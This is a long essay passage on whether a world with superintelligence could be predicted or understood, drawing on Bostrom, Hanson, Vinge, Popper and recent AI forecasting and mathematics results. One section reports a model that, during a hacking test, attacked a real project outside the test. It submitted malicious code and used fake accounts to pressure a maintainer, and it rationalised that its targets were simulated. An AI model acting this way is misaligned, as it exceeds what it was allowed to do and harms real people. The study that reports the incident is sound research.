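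An agent that cared only about its home planet would still have reason to expand. It could use distant matter to build computers to work out how best to run the planet, or defences to protect it. Bostrom expects such an agent to keep spreading until the accelerating expansion of the universe puts the remaining galaxies out of reach.

Bostrom says the argument applies to a superintelligence with no serious rivals, and that a latecomer might find others had already taken everything within reach. An agent that suspected other superintelligences existed might prefer to stay hidden. Bostrom admits that we don't fully understand these strategic questions. The forecast also conflicts with Vinge's suggestion that alien civilisations may be all around us but too weird to notice, and neither man has much evidence. The absence of visible colonies might mean that no civilisation near us has got that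 far, or that the ones that did had no wish to spread.

Even if the forecast is right about where the matter will go, it doesn't predict what the matter will be used for, so it leaves out nearly everything people care about. The sphere might contain happy lives, digits of pi or park benches.

### Trade between superintelligences

Bostrom thinks economics could be used to predict some of what superintelligences do, if there are many of them. Suppose a unit of energy costs 5 near one star and 8 near another, and moving it between them costs 1. Any trader could make a profit of 2 by moving it, and if enough traders did so, the gap would narrow until it was no more than the cost of transport. You can predict this without knowing what the traders are, what they want the energy for or how they move it.

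Bostrom suspected there might not be several independent agents, in which case there would be no market to study. Several agents might also merge, or one might take the energy by force. The prediction is also only about the gap between two prices, so we can't use it to work out whether energy will cost 5 or 5,000, or whether humans will be able to afford any.

### The values of the builders

In the same comments, Bostrom suggested that people might predict the future in much greater detail. Human beings will create the first superintelligences, or may become them, so they should be able to influence what those minds value. The superintelligences will then have the technology to make the world fit their values. To predict the outcome, you would work out which values the most influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears, and then what the world would be like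 if it were made to fit each of those values.

Under Bostrom's track hypothesis, each plausible value has an attractor, the state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. Once history is on a track that leads to one of these states, it will continue until it gets there. A forecaster might not know which track history will take but could still have a short list of the states where it could end.

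The hypothesis depends on the builders making no serious mistake. Bostrom said so at the time, but thought a machine would end up with an unintended goal only if its builders made such a mistake. By 2012 he was less relaxed about this, and wrote that it is probably easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi than one that cares about human welfare. If builders often fail to give a machine the goal they intend, their values are a poor guide to its behaviour. A forecaster might think that five sets of values each have a 10% chance of ending up in charge, and that there is a 50% chance of something nobody intended, in which case the list covers only half the probability. Several groups of builders with different values might also reach a compromise that no forecaster has listed.

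Knowing the right value might not be enough to describe the outcome either. Bostrom asked what a universe containing the greatest possible amount of pleasure would look like, and nobody can say whether it would be full of large minds or small ones.

Still, the track hypothesis has an advantage over the other forecasts because people can sometimes make it true. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's suggestion that we may be able to choose between consequences by choosing between designs, even though we cannot predict a smarter agent's exact actions. If engineers could build a machine that reliably pursued a goal they understood, they would also know a good deal about the future.

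### Limits from physics and computation

The physicist Michael Nielsen tried to avoid the problem of goals by asking what no agent could do. In his contribution to the 1998 exchange, which Yampolskiy also quotes, he took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and argued that the future is predictable to the extent that we have reason to think some possibilities more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to think it very likely. Similarly, people might be able to rule out some futures for a world with superintelligence, even if they could not say which of the rest would happen.

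Nielsen's main examples come from physics. Einstein's special theory of relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is a strong reason to think that faster-than-light signalling is impossible. Theories we already have may imply other limits that no one has noticed. In 1982, two groups of researchers used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s to show that quantum mechanics rules out any device that copies an unknown quantum state. People can therefore learn about the limits of future technology without knowing what the technology will be.

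He also gives an example from computer science, Succinct Circuit Value, which is the problem of finding a circuit's output from a very short description of the circuit. The circuit may be far too large to build. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve this problem efficiently in general. A superintelligence could solve easy cases or reach its goal another way, but greater intelligence wouldn't remove the limit.

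These exclusions are more secure than the forecasts about motives because they hold whatever the superintelligence wants. But some are more secure than others. A theorem holds as long as its assumptions do, whereas a law of physics could turn out to be an approximation. Other limits are conjectures that experts rely on but that could be false.

The larger weakness is that the exclusions leave so many outcomes possible. The speed of light limits how quickly a superintelligence in another galaxy could reach us, but it doesn't help predict whether schools will still exist. Nielsen acknowledged this, saying he wasn't sure we could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop, and that such forecasts are difficult enough for the society we already have.

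### Hanson's uploads

Robin Hanson has tried to forecast those institutions. He works mostly with uploads, human minds copied into computers, and applies ordinary economics to them. In 1998 he expected some bursts of economic growth once people could easily modify uploads and the number of workers was no longer limited by how fast human bodies reproduce. Raising and training a new worker takes about 20 years, while copying a trained upload would take only moments.

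The effect on wages shows how such a forecast works. Suppose a copy of a good accountant costs $2 an hour to run on a computer. If clients are paying $50 an hour, anyone who makes more copies can charge less and still make money. If people are free to make copies, competition will push the wage down towards $2. You can work this out without knowing what the accountant is thinking or how the computer runs the mind.

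Hanson set out his forecasts for a wider audience in "Economics of the Singularity", an article in the June 2008 issue of IEEE Spectrum. The published version says he expects a change "more dramatic" than those brought by farming and industry. Hanson thought this wording was a bit too bold. His last draft had said that the change "may" come and might be "just as dramatic". Vinge praised the article for its "spectacular insights" and for avoiding much of the subject's distracting weirdness, but added that weirdness "necessarily leaks" into the later part.

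Vinge's remark identifies the main weakness of Hanson's forecast. An upload is a human mind, so Hanson can assume that it wants roughly what people want and responds to prices as people do. In Vinge's terms, a society of fast uploads would be only weakly superhuman. The forecast becomes less reliable as uploads change themselves into something else or build minds that were never human. It also depends on people copying human brains before they build superintelligence in some other way, and so far AI has advanced by training artificial networks instead. Hanson's work is good evidence that people can think usefully about one kind of world after superhuman minds arrive, but weaker evidence that they could do so if those minds were strongly superhuman.

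### Which versions of the definition survive

Some of these forecasts are sound, so the strong claim that nothing useful can be known about the world after superintelligence is false. If a superintelligence has a goal it can achieve, and nothing more powerful opposes it, the world will come to satisfy that goal. Knowing this is useful to anyone who has a say in what the goal will be. Mathematical theorems also establish some limits on what a superintelligence could do. A defender of the strong claim could reply that this knowledge is too limited to count, but then "completely unknowable" would mean only that we know less than we would like.

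The claim of unpredictability still holds if it is limited to the steps. People will be unable to foresee the particular inventions, plans and arguments of minds far better than their own, for the same reasons they could not foresee Deep Blue's moves. If a singularity is the point beyond which people cannot foresee events in that much detail, superintelligence would cause one.

The weak claim is that the world after superintelligence will be harder to understand in advance than past change was. It depends more on whether people know the goals of the minds in charge than on how hard it is to predict a clever agent's moves. In the past, people could not foresee what inventors would come up with, but they had a fair idea of what inventors and their customers wanted, such as food, health, comfort and status. If a superintelligence's goals were unknown, forecasters would lack that knowledge too,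 which would be a stronger reason to accept the weak claim.

If a superintelligence's goal were known, the broad outcome could even be easier to predict than in the past. Human history is partly the result of many people with conflicting aims, and it often turns out in ways none of them wanted. A superintelligence with no rivals would have nobody in its way. Someone who knew that it wanted as many park benches as possible could say more about the world in ten thousand years than anyone in 1800 could have said about the year 2000, even with no idea how it would make the benches.

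## Whether people could understand what they could not foresee

People can understand something they didn't foresee, as they do when a joke's punchline surprises them. A superintelligence might likewise keep doing things that nobody expected but that made sense once somebody explained them. Or people might be as unable to understand the explanations as they were to predict the actions. The unpredictability definition covers both cases, but only in the first could people learn from each surprise and perhaps object to the next one. In the second, they would not understand what had happened however long they studied it.

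People can also foresee something without understanding it, as with the tangled payroll program. Finney (1998), a programmer on the Extropians' list, thought that we might be like ants to the minds that follow the singularity and still be able to predict some of their behaviour, as ants can predict some of ours. People often rely on such predictions. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1984) observed, in the "Society of Mind" version of an epilogue to Vinge's novel *True Names*, that you ride in other people's cars without knowing how the drivers work, and sometimes drive yourself to work "not knowing how you work, yourself". He thought we nearly always cope by pretending that each strange thing resembles something we already know.

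In the 1998 exchange about Vinge's idea, Bostrom pointed out that people might understand a future in the abstract without being able to imagine living in it. If we knew that a superintelligence would fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible, we might still have no idea what such bliss felt like. Bostrom accepted that posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us in this sense as we are to goldfish, but didn't think this would stop us from usefully predicting much of what they did. Similarly, someone deaf from birth can learn the physics of sound and work out which notes will clash.

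### Goldfish and general minds

Vinge, in phrases that Hanson quotes, compares people's relation to posthumans with goldfish's relation to us, "permanently clueless" about a greater mind's world. The word "permanently" makes this a claim about understanding as well as foresight. A goldfish can't predict that its owner will go on holiday, and nobody can explain the holiday to it afterwards.

Hanson doubted that intelligence forms a single scale on which each creature is unable to understand anything far above it. He thought goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought, so more time or a clearer explanation wouldn't help them. People have a general language that can express a huge range of claims, and sciences that study many kinds of minds. Hanson allowed that we might need new concepts to understand the most successful future minds, but he saw little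 reason to think we couldn't develop them or have somebody explain them to us. He noted how much people had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work.

Quantum computers are a weak example because people invented the idea themselves, but Hanson's main point is sound. The goldfish comparison, like the dog comparison, assumes an equally wide gap above us without showing that there is one.

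In *Incomprehensible Minds*, Hanson (1998) also noted that researchers can already describe a "zoo of possible minds" with different strengths and weaknesses. He argued that anyone who expects incomprehensible minds has to believe that, long before all the minds in this zoo exist, creatures we cannot now imagine will start to appear and will be the ones that matter. Hanson found it more natural to expect our view of the future to become gradually less clear. He thought that with enough people and time, we could understand "just about anything important".

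Sullivan made a bolder claim in his contribution to the exchange: "All undamaged human beings, and other sentiences, share the same area of comprehensibility." He imagined all truths as a square, with human knowledge as a branching tree inside it. A superhuman mind might find every branch as obvious as we find counting, and quickly add several more layers. The new branches would still be inside the square, and a broad-minded person with enough time and desire to learn could probably understand them.

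Sullivan compared people to a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and superhumans to one with 16 megabytes. The second has about 4,000 times as much memory, but both are general-purpose computers, unlike a wristwatch. He saw no evidence that anything could be to us what a computer is to a wristwatch. He admitted that some ideas might have too many parts for our memories to hold. He added, as a corollary to his thesis, that he might never know if it was wrong.

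The physicist David Deutsch later defended a similar view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which describes people as "universal explainers". Number systems illustrate this universality. Tally marks soon become unmanageable for large numbers, but with ten digits and a rule about their positions you can write any whole number, and an eleventh digit wouldn't let you write any more. Deutsch thinks a mind that can create and criticise explanations has reached a similar limit and can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. Another mind might be faster or have a better memory, but people can make up for that with computers. Deutsch also holds that nobody can foresee what future knowledge will contain, so in his view people could fail to predict a discovery and still be able to understand it once it was made.

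The weak point in this argument is the step from computing to understanding. Computer scientists have an exact definition of a universal computer and can prove that particular machines meet it. Nobody has an equally exact definition of an explanation, so Deutsch's claim is a conjecture, though a reasonable one. A person can also carry out a computation without understanding it. The operator of Turing's paper machine, for example, could play chess without knowing why any of the moves were good.

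### Vinge's superhuman with good intuition

Vinge had no decisive answer to Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he had come to think it plausible that a superhuman's conscious thought might be no deeper than a person's, with far greater powers working beneath it. He drew on Minsky's theory that a mind is a society of many simpler agents. A superhuman's society would be vastly more complicated than ours. Its "apex agent" would make decisions from what the lower agents sent it and might not seem much deeper than a human, although the society as a whole would be more creative and competent.

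Such a mind would be easier to get to know than Vinge's goldfish comparison suggests, but its decisions might still be hard to understand. You could have an ordinary conversation with the apex agent and ask why it had closed a factory, and it might truthfully answer that it had felt right. The reasons would be spread across a huge number of lower agents, and the apex agent might understand them no better than you did.

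It might also sincerely give you the wrong reasons, as people do. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining the choice.

Vinge raised a more extreme possibility in his reply to Nielsen, who had compared the difference between superhumans and people to that between people and bacteria. People might not recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence, and might take it for "just another force of nature". Nobody would then think to ask it for an explanation. But people have come to understand many forces of nature without such explanations.

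### Ideas that a mind cannot form

The philosopher Colin McGinn's 1989 paper "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" gives the best-known argument that some truths are beyond human understanding. McGinn calls a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that theory. Rats are closed to some ideas that monkeys can grasp, and monkeys are closed to some that humans can. Since human brains evolved too, McGinn saw no reason to expect them to be open to everything. An idea we are closed to needn't be strange in itself, and a differently built mind might find it easy.

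McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. We learn about our experiences by introspection, which doesn't reveal anything about neurons, and we learn about neurons by observing brains, where we don't find any experiences however closely we look. McGinn argued that neither method can give us a concept of whatever connects the two, so we will probably never understand the connection, even though it is natural.

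An obvious reply is that scientists often explain what they observe by forming concepts of things they cannot observe, as physicists did with the electromagnetic field. McGinn answered that explaining observations of the brain will only ever require further physical concepts. He may be right, but this is a prediction about the future of science, and such predictions have a poor record.

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals. A monkey can't understand questions about electrons, let alone the answers. People do understand the question of how brains produce consciousness, so their position isn't much like the monkey's. This is a good reply about consciousness, but there could be other questions that no human can even ask. Nobody could give an example of one, which makes the possibility hard to support or rule out.

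Even if people cannot understand some ideas, a superintelligence might seldom need them. It could make most of its medicines and machines using ideas that are new to us but that we could learn. Anyone who claims that its world would be mostly incomprehensible would have to show that the ideas we cannot understand are the ones that matter most. Hanson said his opponents had to believe something very close to this.

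### When an explanation takes too long

An explanation that people could understand in principle is of little use to them if it takes longer than a lifetime to learn. Suppose a superintelligence designs a machine that depends on 200 new fields of science, each taking a person five years to learn. One person would need 1,000 years to learn them all. A team of 200 could learn one field each in five years, and Hanson rightly noted that groups already understand things that no single person does. But each member would have to trust the others about the remaining 199 fields, and perhaps nobody could see how they all fit together.

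Superintelligences could produce new ideas faster than people could absorb them, even if each idea was easy to understand. If they produced 100 important ideas a day and people could absorb only ten, people would be nearly 33,000 ideas behind after a year, and no one would ever understand most of them. Sullivan accepted that such a "practical singularity" was possible, in which beings that think a thousand times faster than we do "swamp us all", but he didn't consider it inevitable.

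A lot therefore depends on Hanson's condition that we have enough people and time. But an explanation can be much shorter than the search that led to it. Finding a proof may mean trying thousands of ideas that fail, and a reader of the proof can skip them.

### The mathematics of 2026

AI systems provided a limited test in 2026, when they proved some results that experts hadn't expected. One concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a logical formula, where each condition involves three variables. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, for some constant c greater than zero, every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps.

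Many researchers relied on this hypothesis or a stronger version of it. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that we couldn't be completely confident of the stronger version, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it in the near future. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that both versions were false. Its method replaces the constant c with a quantity that shrinks towards zero as n grows, roughly log log n/√(log n). It shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring a constant factor, it is 1 when n is about 65,000 and still one half when n has 78 digits. Fortnow expects the method will never beat the best practical methods.

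Anthropic posted its own refutation the next day. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found its core on 16 October without human input, producing 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output. That is very roughly ten million words, or almost 700 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The website that hosts the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

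People outside the companies caught up quickly. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that by 28 October Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a follow-up proof that aimed at simplicity instead of the best possible bound. In November Siggy, a blogger with a doctorate in physics, published a rough outline for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026). *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a self-contained, 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that came about a month after the first announcements.

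Something similar had happened earlier in October with two other problems. In 3SUM, the task is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), it is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. Computer scientists had conjectured that no algorithm could solve 3SUM for n numbers in meaningfully less than n² time, or APSP for n points in meaningfully less than n³ time. According to an October 2026 note by Virginia Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model disproved both conjectures, and she and Josh Alman then simplified and strengthened the proof. They set out the result in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (2026). *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), from the same month, builds on their paper.

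This is good evidence that people can understand results they didn't foresee. Simplifying a proof normally requires knowing which parts of it matter, and strengthening it requires seeing where the original argument was looser than it had to be. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine that AI models would be finding proofs within five years. He says he has given up predicting what they will prove next, but he still explains the results to his readers.

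People didn't always reach that understanding on their own. Mazor and Pass credit themselves with the main ideas of their proof, but they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible constructions. If AI systems can help people understand what other AI systems have discovered, that supports Hanson's guess that somebody could explain new concepts to us, but people may also come to depend on AI systems for those explanations.

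Checking a proof is also easier than understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a graduate student in 1985 he spent many hours checking every step of a proof by Johan Håstad. When his adviser, Michael Sipser, asked for the intuition behind it, Fortnow "had nothing". He says he really understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof. He gave up on fully understanding some other famous human-written proofs.

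Computers have widened this gap between checking and understanding. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, describes how the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. On 20 November he published a four-page announcement and a formal proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Reading the proof at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years. Mathematicians can know that the hypothesis is true long before most of them know why. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* makes a similar distinction. It calls the company's new manuscripts "raw research data" and describes how OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

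The test was also easier than the one Vinge had in mind. People had posed all these problems and knew what an answer would look like. The models had learned from human mathematics, and Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT cites 92 references. A strongly superhuman mind might work on questions that nobody had asked, using concepts it had not learned from people. The 2026 results are therefore much better evidence about minds somewhat ahead of ours in one field than about minds as far above us as we are above goldfish.

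### Plans and values

A reader who can check that every step of a proof follows from the ones before doesn't need to trust its author. A plan can still require trust even when the reader understands every step. Suppose a superintelligence proposes to rebuild a country's electricity grid in 40 steps, and engineers can follow all 40. They still can't tell from the plan alone whether its demand forecasts are right. Nor can they tell whether the new control system has an undisclosed second purpose, because an explanation can mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true.

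Values are even harder to check. If a superintelligence says it wants people to flourish, anyone can understand the sentence, but understanding it doesn't show that it is true. A mind with simple values may also be unsafe. For example, a child could understand a superintelligence that wanted only park benches, but it would not care whether people were harmed.

The timing of understanding also matters. If mathematicians needed a month to follow a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, they would lose very little by the delay, because the proof would still be there to study. If a superintelligence carries out a plan before anyone has understood it, even a perfect explanation a month later may come too late to stop it.

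## Whether there is a point at which prediction fails

Nick Szabo, an American computer scientist, thought the unpredictability definition covered far too much. In a 2011 blog post he wrote that if a singularity is a point past which we cannot predict, then the stock market is "an ongoing, rolling singularity", and so is most of the weather. He argued that futurists are already bad at predicting the future, and asked what would be new about an unpredictable one.

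Szabo also listed social changes that hardly anyone predicted. Few people in the 1440s imagined a society in which most people could read, and few in the early 1950s expected the sexual revolution. He called such changes "unpredictably unpredictable, not predictably unpredictable". People who announce a singularity make the odd claim that they know in advance when foresight will fail.

The definition deals with part of this objection because it requires the unpredictability to come from minds more capable than ours, which rules out storms. The stock market is a harder case, since an amateur investor competes with people who have better information and faster computers. But those people are human, so they are not more capable than humanity as a whole. Szabo's examples are therefore not singularities, but he could still be right that the future after superintelligence would be no harder to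 predict than the futures people have always faced.

### Limits that apply to any predictor

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history. He reasoned that what people know strongly affects what happens, and that nobody can scientifically predict what they will only discover later, because working out a discovery in detail means making it now. Popper applied this argument to any scientific predictor, including a calculating machine or a society of predictors.

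Even the person closest to a discovery may not expect it. On the morning of 19 September 1994, Andrew Wiles was about to give up on repairing his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when the missing idea came to him. But people do know something about future discoveries. Dmitri Mendeleev used the gaps in his periodic table to describe elements that no one had found. Hardly anyone would be equally happy to bet for or against a commercial fusion plant running by 2030 at even odds, as they would be if they had no idea whether it will happen. Popper accepted many kinds of social prediction, and his argument excludes only those that depend on knowledge nobody has yet.

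Superhuman AI would not change this argument, but more of the near future would depend on new knowledge. Suppose that in some industry there is a 2% chance each year of a discovery that makes every existing forecast worthless. A 20-year forecast has a 67% chance of surviving. If AI makes such discoveries ten times as frequent, that chance drops to about 2%, and a two-year forecast is only as safe as a 20-year one was before. Popper's argument also applies only to a predictor's own discoveries. A superintelligence might foresee quite well what human scientists would find, as a teacher can often tell which theorem a class is about to discover.

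Chaos is another general limit on prediction. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends useful forecasts by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives the example of pinball, in which nobody, however intelligent, can plan a shot beyond a few bounces.

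Chaos limits a superintelligence as well as us. AI Impacts argues that where a brain's activity is chaotic, even the best physically possible copy would stop matching the original within about a second. If so, a superintelligence could not carry out a plan that depended on somebody's exact reactions a week later. Statistical forecasts often still hold, however, and a capable agent might even make an unstable system more predictable by controlling it. For example, nobody can predict which way a broom standing on its end will fall, but a person can keep it upright on their palm by constantly correcting its balance.

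Computer science provides a third limit. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted, so the prediction would be wrong. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. So no general method can check whether an arbitrary program will ever do something harmful.

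This theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because it concerns one method that works for all programs and has no deadline. You can always find out what a program does in its first million steps by running it. People can also prove things about a particular program, especially one written with proof in mind, as researchers did in 2009 for seL4, the core of an operating system. The theorem applied to payroll programs in the 1960s just as much as it will apply to a superintelligence. What AI adds is practical. Nobody writes today's large models in a form that makes proofs easy, and a system that reads forecasts about itself can choose to falsify them. (A general who learns which road the enemy expects him to take can do that too.)

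### The background to ordinary forecasts

Szabo was right that there is little new in these general limits. But one reader of his post objected that people can predict a great deal about the weather and the markets. Scientists' forecasts of climate warming differ by only a few degrees. Share prices tend to rise over the decades, and the size of their daily movements follows a pattern, though very large movements are more common than a bell curve would suggest. By contrast, the reader said, we can't predict whether humans, or anything at all, will exist after a singularity.

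Forecasters know the ordinary limits of their predictions because they assume, usually without saying so, that human motives and abilities will stay roughly the same. A town council that wants to know how many homes it will need in 2046 looks at births, deaths, migration and the speed of its builders. It assumes that people will still grow old and that nobody will be able to put up a thousand homes overnight. Its estimate might be wrong by a fifth. But if a superintelligence cured ageing and built homes overnight, the council would have no reason to expect an error of about that size, because the rates it used would no longer be stable.

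This is the best reply to Szabo, and it shows how his historical examples differ from a singularity. Literacy changed what people could do and know, but people who learned to read had the same kind of brain as their grandparents and wanted many of the same things.

The reply is stronger for abilities than for motives. Superintelligence would by definition change what is possible, whatever its goals. Human motives would stop being useful for prediction only if the machines acted on aims that people didn't share or know about. If the machines mostly did what human customers asked, the council could still assume that people want somewhere to live.

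### A wall or a fog

Vinge wrote of an opaque wall across the future. In the 1998 exchange about his idea, Hanson saw "no sharp horizon" and thought our vision "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". New kinds of minds might make prediction somewhat harder.

Alexander Chislenko, another contributor, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because a horizon implies an observer, can have many points of entry and is always elusive. He noted that every prediction is an observer's estimate of particular quantities a certain time ahead. A trader may be unable to predict the wheat price beyond next week, while an astronomer can predict eclipses centuries ahead. Chislenko thought the singularity had already arrived for most people, because nobody had a relevant model of how modern society was developing. He expected further change to look faster to them but about equally confusing.

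Chislenko was surely right that there is no single date after which nobody can predict anything. But many people could lose the ability to predict far ahead at the same time if their forecasts depend on the same assumption. A town council, an insurance company and an army all assume that people will go on making the important decisions. If that stopped being true, all three would find their forecasts useless at once, and it would be fair to call that a point at which prediction fails.

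Hanson's fog is compatible with a point at which prediction fails. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance of an event that removes the background. You can be 95% confident that the background will still be there in one year, 77% in five, 60% in ten and 36% in twenty. Unless you know the date of the event, your confidence declines gradually the further ahead you look, even if the event itself takes only a week. The gradual fading that Hanson described is therefore poor evidence against a sudden break.

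One way to distinguish a gradual decline in predictability from a point at which prediction fails is to score forecasts made a year ahead. Scores that get slightly worse each year would suggest a gradual decline, while a sudden failure across many subjects would suggest that people have passed such a point. The same scores could test the weak claim, for which Vinge never offered a measure, by comparing how well people forecast the 2030s with how well they forecast the 2010s. The questions would have to be of similar difficulty, and choosing them fairly would not be easy.

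### Forecasting with help from AI

If the horizon depends on the observer, better tools might push it back. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares AI forecasting bots with professional human forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. Two equally good teams would differ by at least this much over 90% of the time, so the gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The four best individual forecasters were still human, and a team of all 274 bots lost by 12.08 points.

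Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he considered them close. A model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, his company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He adds that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis, so a contest between people and bots may partly compare two ways of using AI.

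In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) recalls that people who extrapolate trends had long predicted that AI would beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. By Metaculus's figures the bots have drawn level, so the prediction looks reasonable so far. It concerned when machines would acquire a particular mental ability, which a believer in the strong claim might have expected to be unpredictable.

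These results do not yet mean that people can predict further into the future. A bot that matches the best professionals makes good forecasts easier to get, but doesn't improve on the best ones. A tournament that reports its scores after one season can only use questions that resolve within months, and human society changes little in that time.

The argument that a lesser mind cannot predict every action of a greater one also applies to machines, so an AI would struggle to predict a more capable AI just as a person would. People would do better to ask the more capable AI about its plans. If it answered honestly and did what it said, the future could be easier to predict than it is now.

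### How predictable current AI is

An incident in July 2026 showed that a model's conduct can differ greatly from its statements. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack a real software project unrelated to the test (AISI, 2026). It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world harm resulted.

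In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the incident and questioned the model about the situation. The model frequently attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. In its reasoning, it frequently concluded that the targets were only simulated, and gave invalid justifications. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. Someone who expected the model to avoid whatever it called harmful would have predicted its behaviour wrongly, although its answers about harm were not forecasts of what it would do.

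*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that a model's rating of its own skill at a task is a comparatively poor guide to whether it will succeed. The models' probabilities for individual cases were usually not calibrated, but they still contained some information, because the models tended to be more accurate when they gave more extreme answers.

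Measuring models from outside works better. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rated the demands of each question in 63 tasks on 18 scales and profiled the abilities of 15 models. Comparing a question's demands with a model's profile could be used to predict whether the model would succeed on that question. The method's advantage over other predictors was clearest on new tasks and benchmarks.

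Some rare behaviour is predictable too. A model that refuses a dangerous request thousands of times may comply once, and a test with a few hundred requests could easily miss this. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability p of a harmful answer to each request and examined how the highest p rose with the number of requests. They found that −ln p for the riskiest request tends to shrink by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in the number of requests.

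Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests succeeds once in 10,000 tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. The forecast assumes the same proportional fall for each further tenfold increase in requests. That gives 5.2 for 10,000 requests, or about one success in 180 tries, and 3.9 for 100,000, or about one in 49. A developer could therefore learn of the danger from a small test in which no request had succeeded.

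Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure, which is decent accuracy for events nobody had seen. But like the town council, they assumed that conditions would stay the same: that requests after release would resemble those in the test, and that nobody would adapt to the model's refusals.

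A different question is whether more capable models make more predictable mistakes. If a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too high, you can subtract the two kilograms, but you can't correct a scale that is right on average and varies unpredictably from one reading to the next. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this by asking a model the same question at least 30 times and splitting its error with the formula error = bias² + variance. Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

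The researchers' tests included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk, and the models they tested included Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors became, even when comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

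A model can become more incoherent while its answers become less erratic, because incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance. If a model's error is 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, its incoherence is 25%. A better model with an error of 0.10, of which 0.05 is variance, has an incoherence of 50%, although its variance is half as large. The models are also from 2025, so the findings may not hold for those of late 2026, let alone for a superintelligence. If they do hold, people will have more trouble predicting an agent's results as well as its steps, because they can only be confident of a result if the agent reliably achieves its goal. A system that failed in this way would be unpredictable for the same reason as RandomBlue, the program that picks its chess moves at random. That would be a serious practical problem, but not a singularity in Vinge's sense.

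### A steady trend that broke

People usually forecast the next generation of models by extending a trend. Chislenko was sceptical of such extrapolation, and recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Even a better-supported trend can break without much warning.

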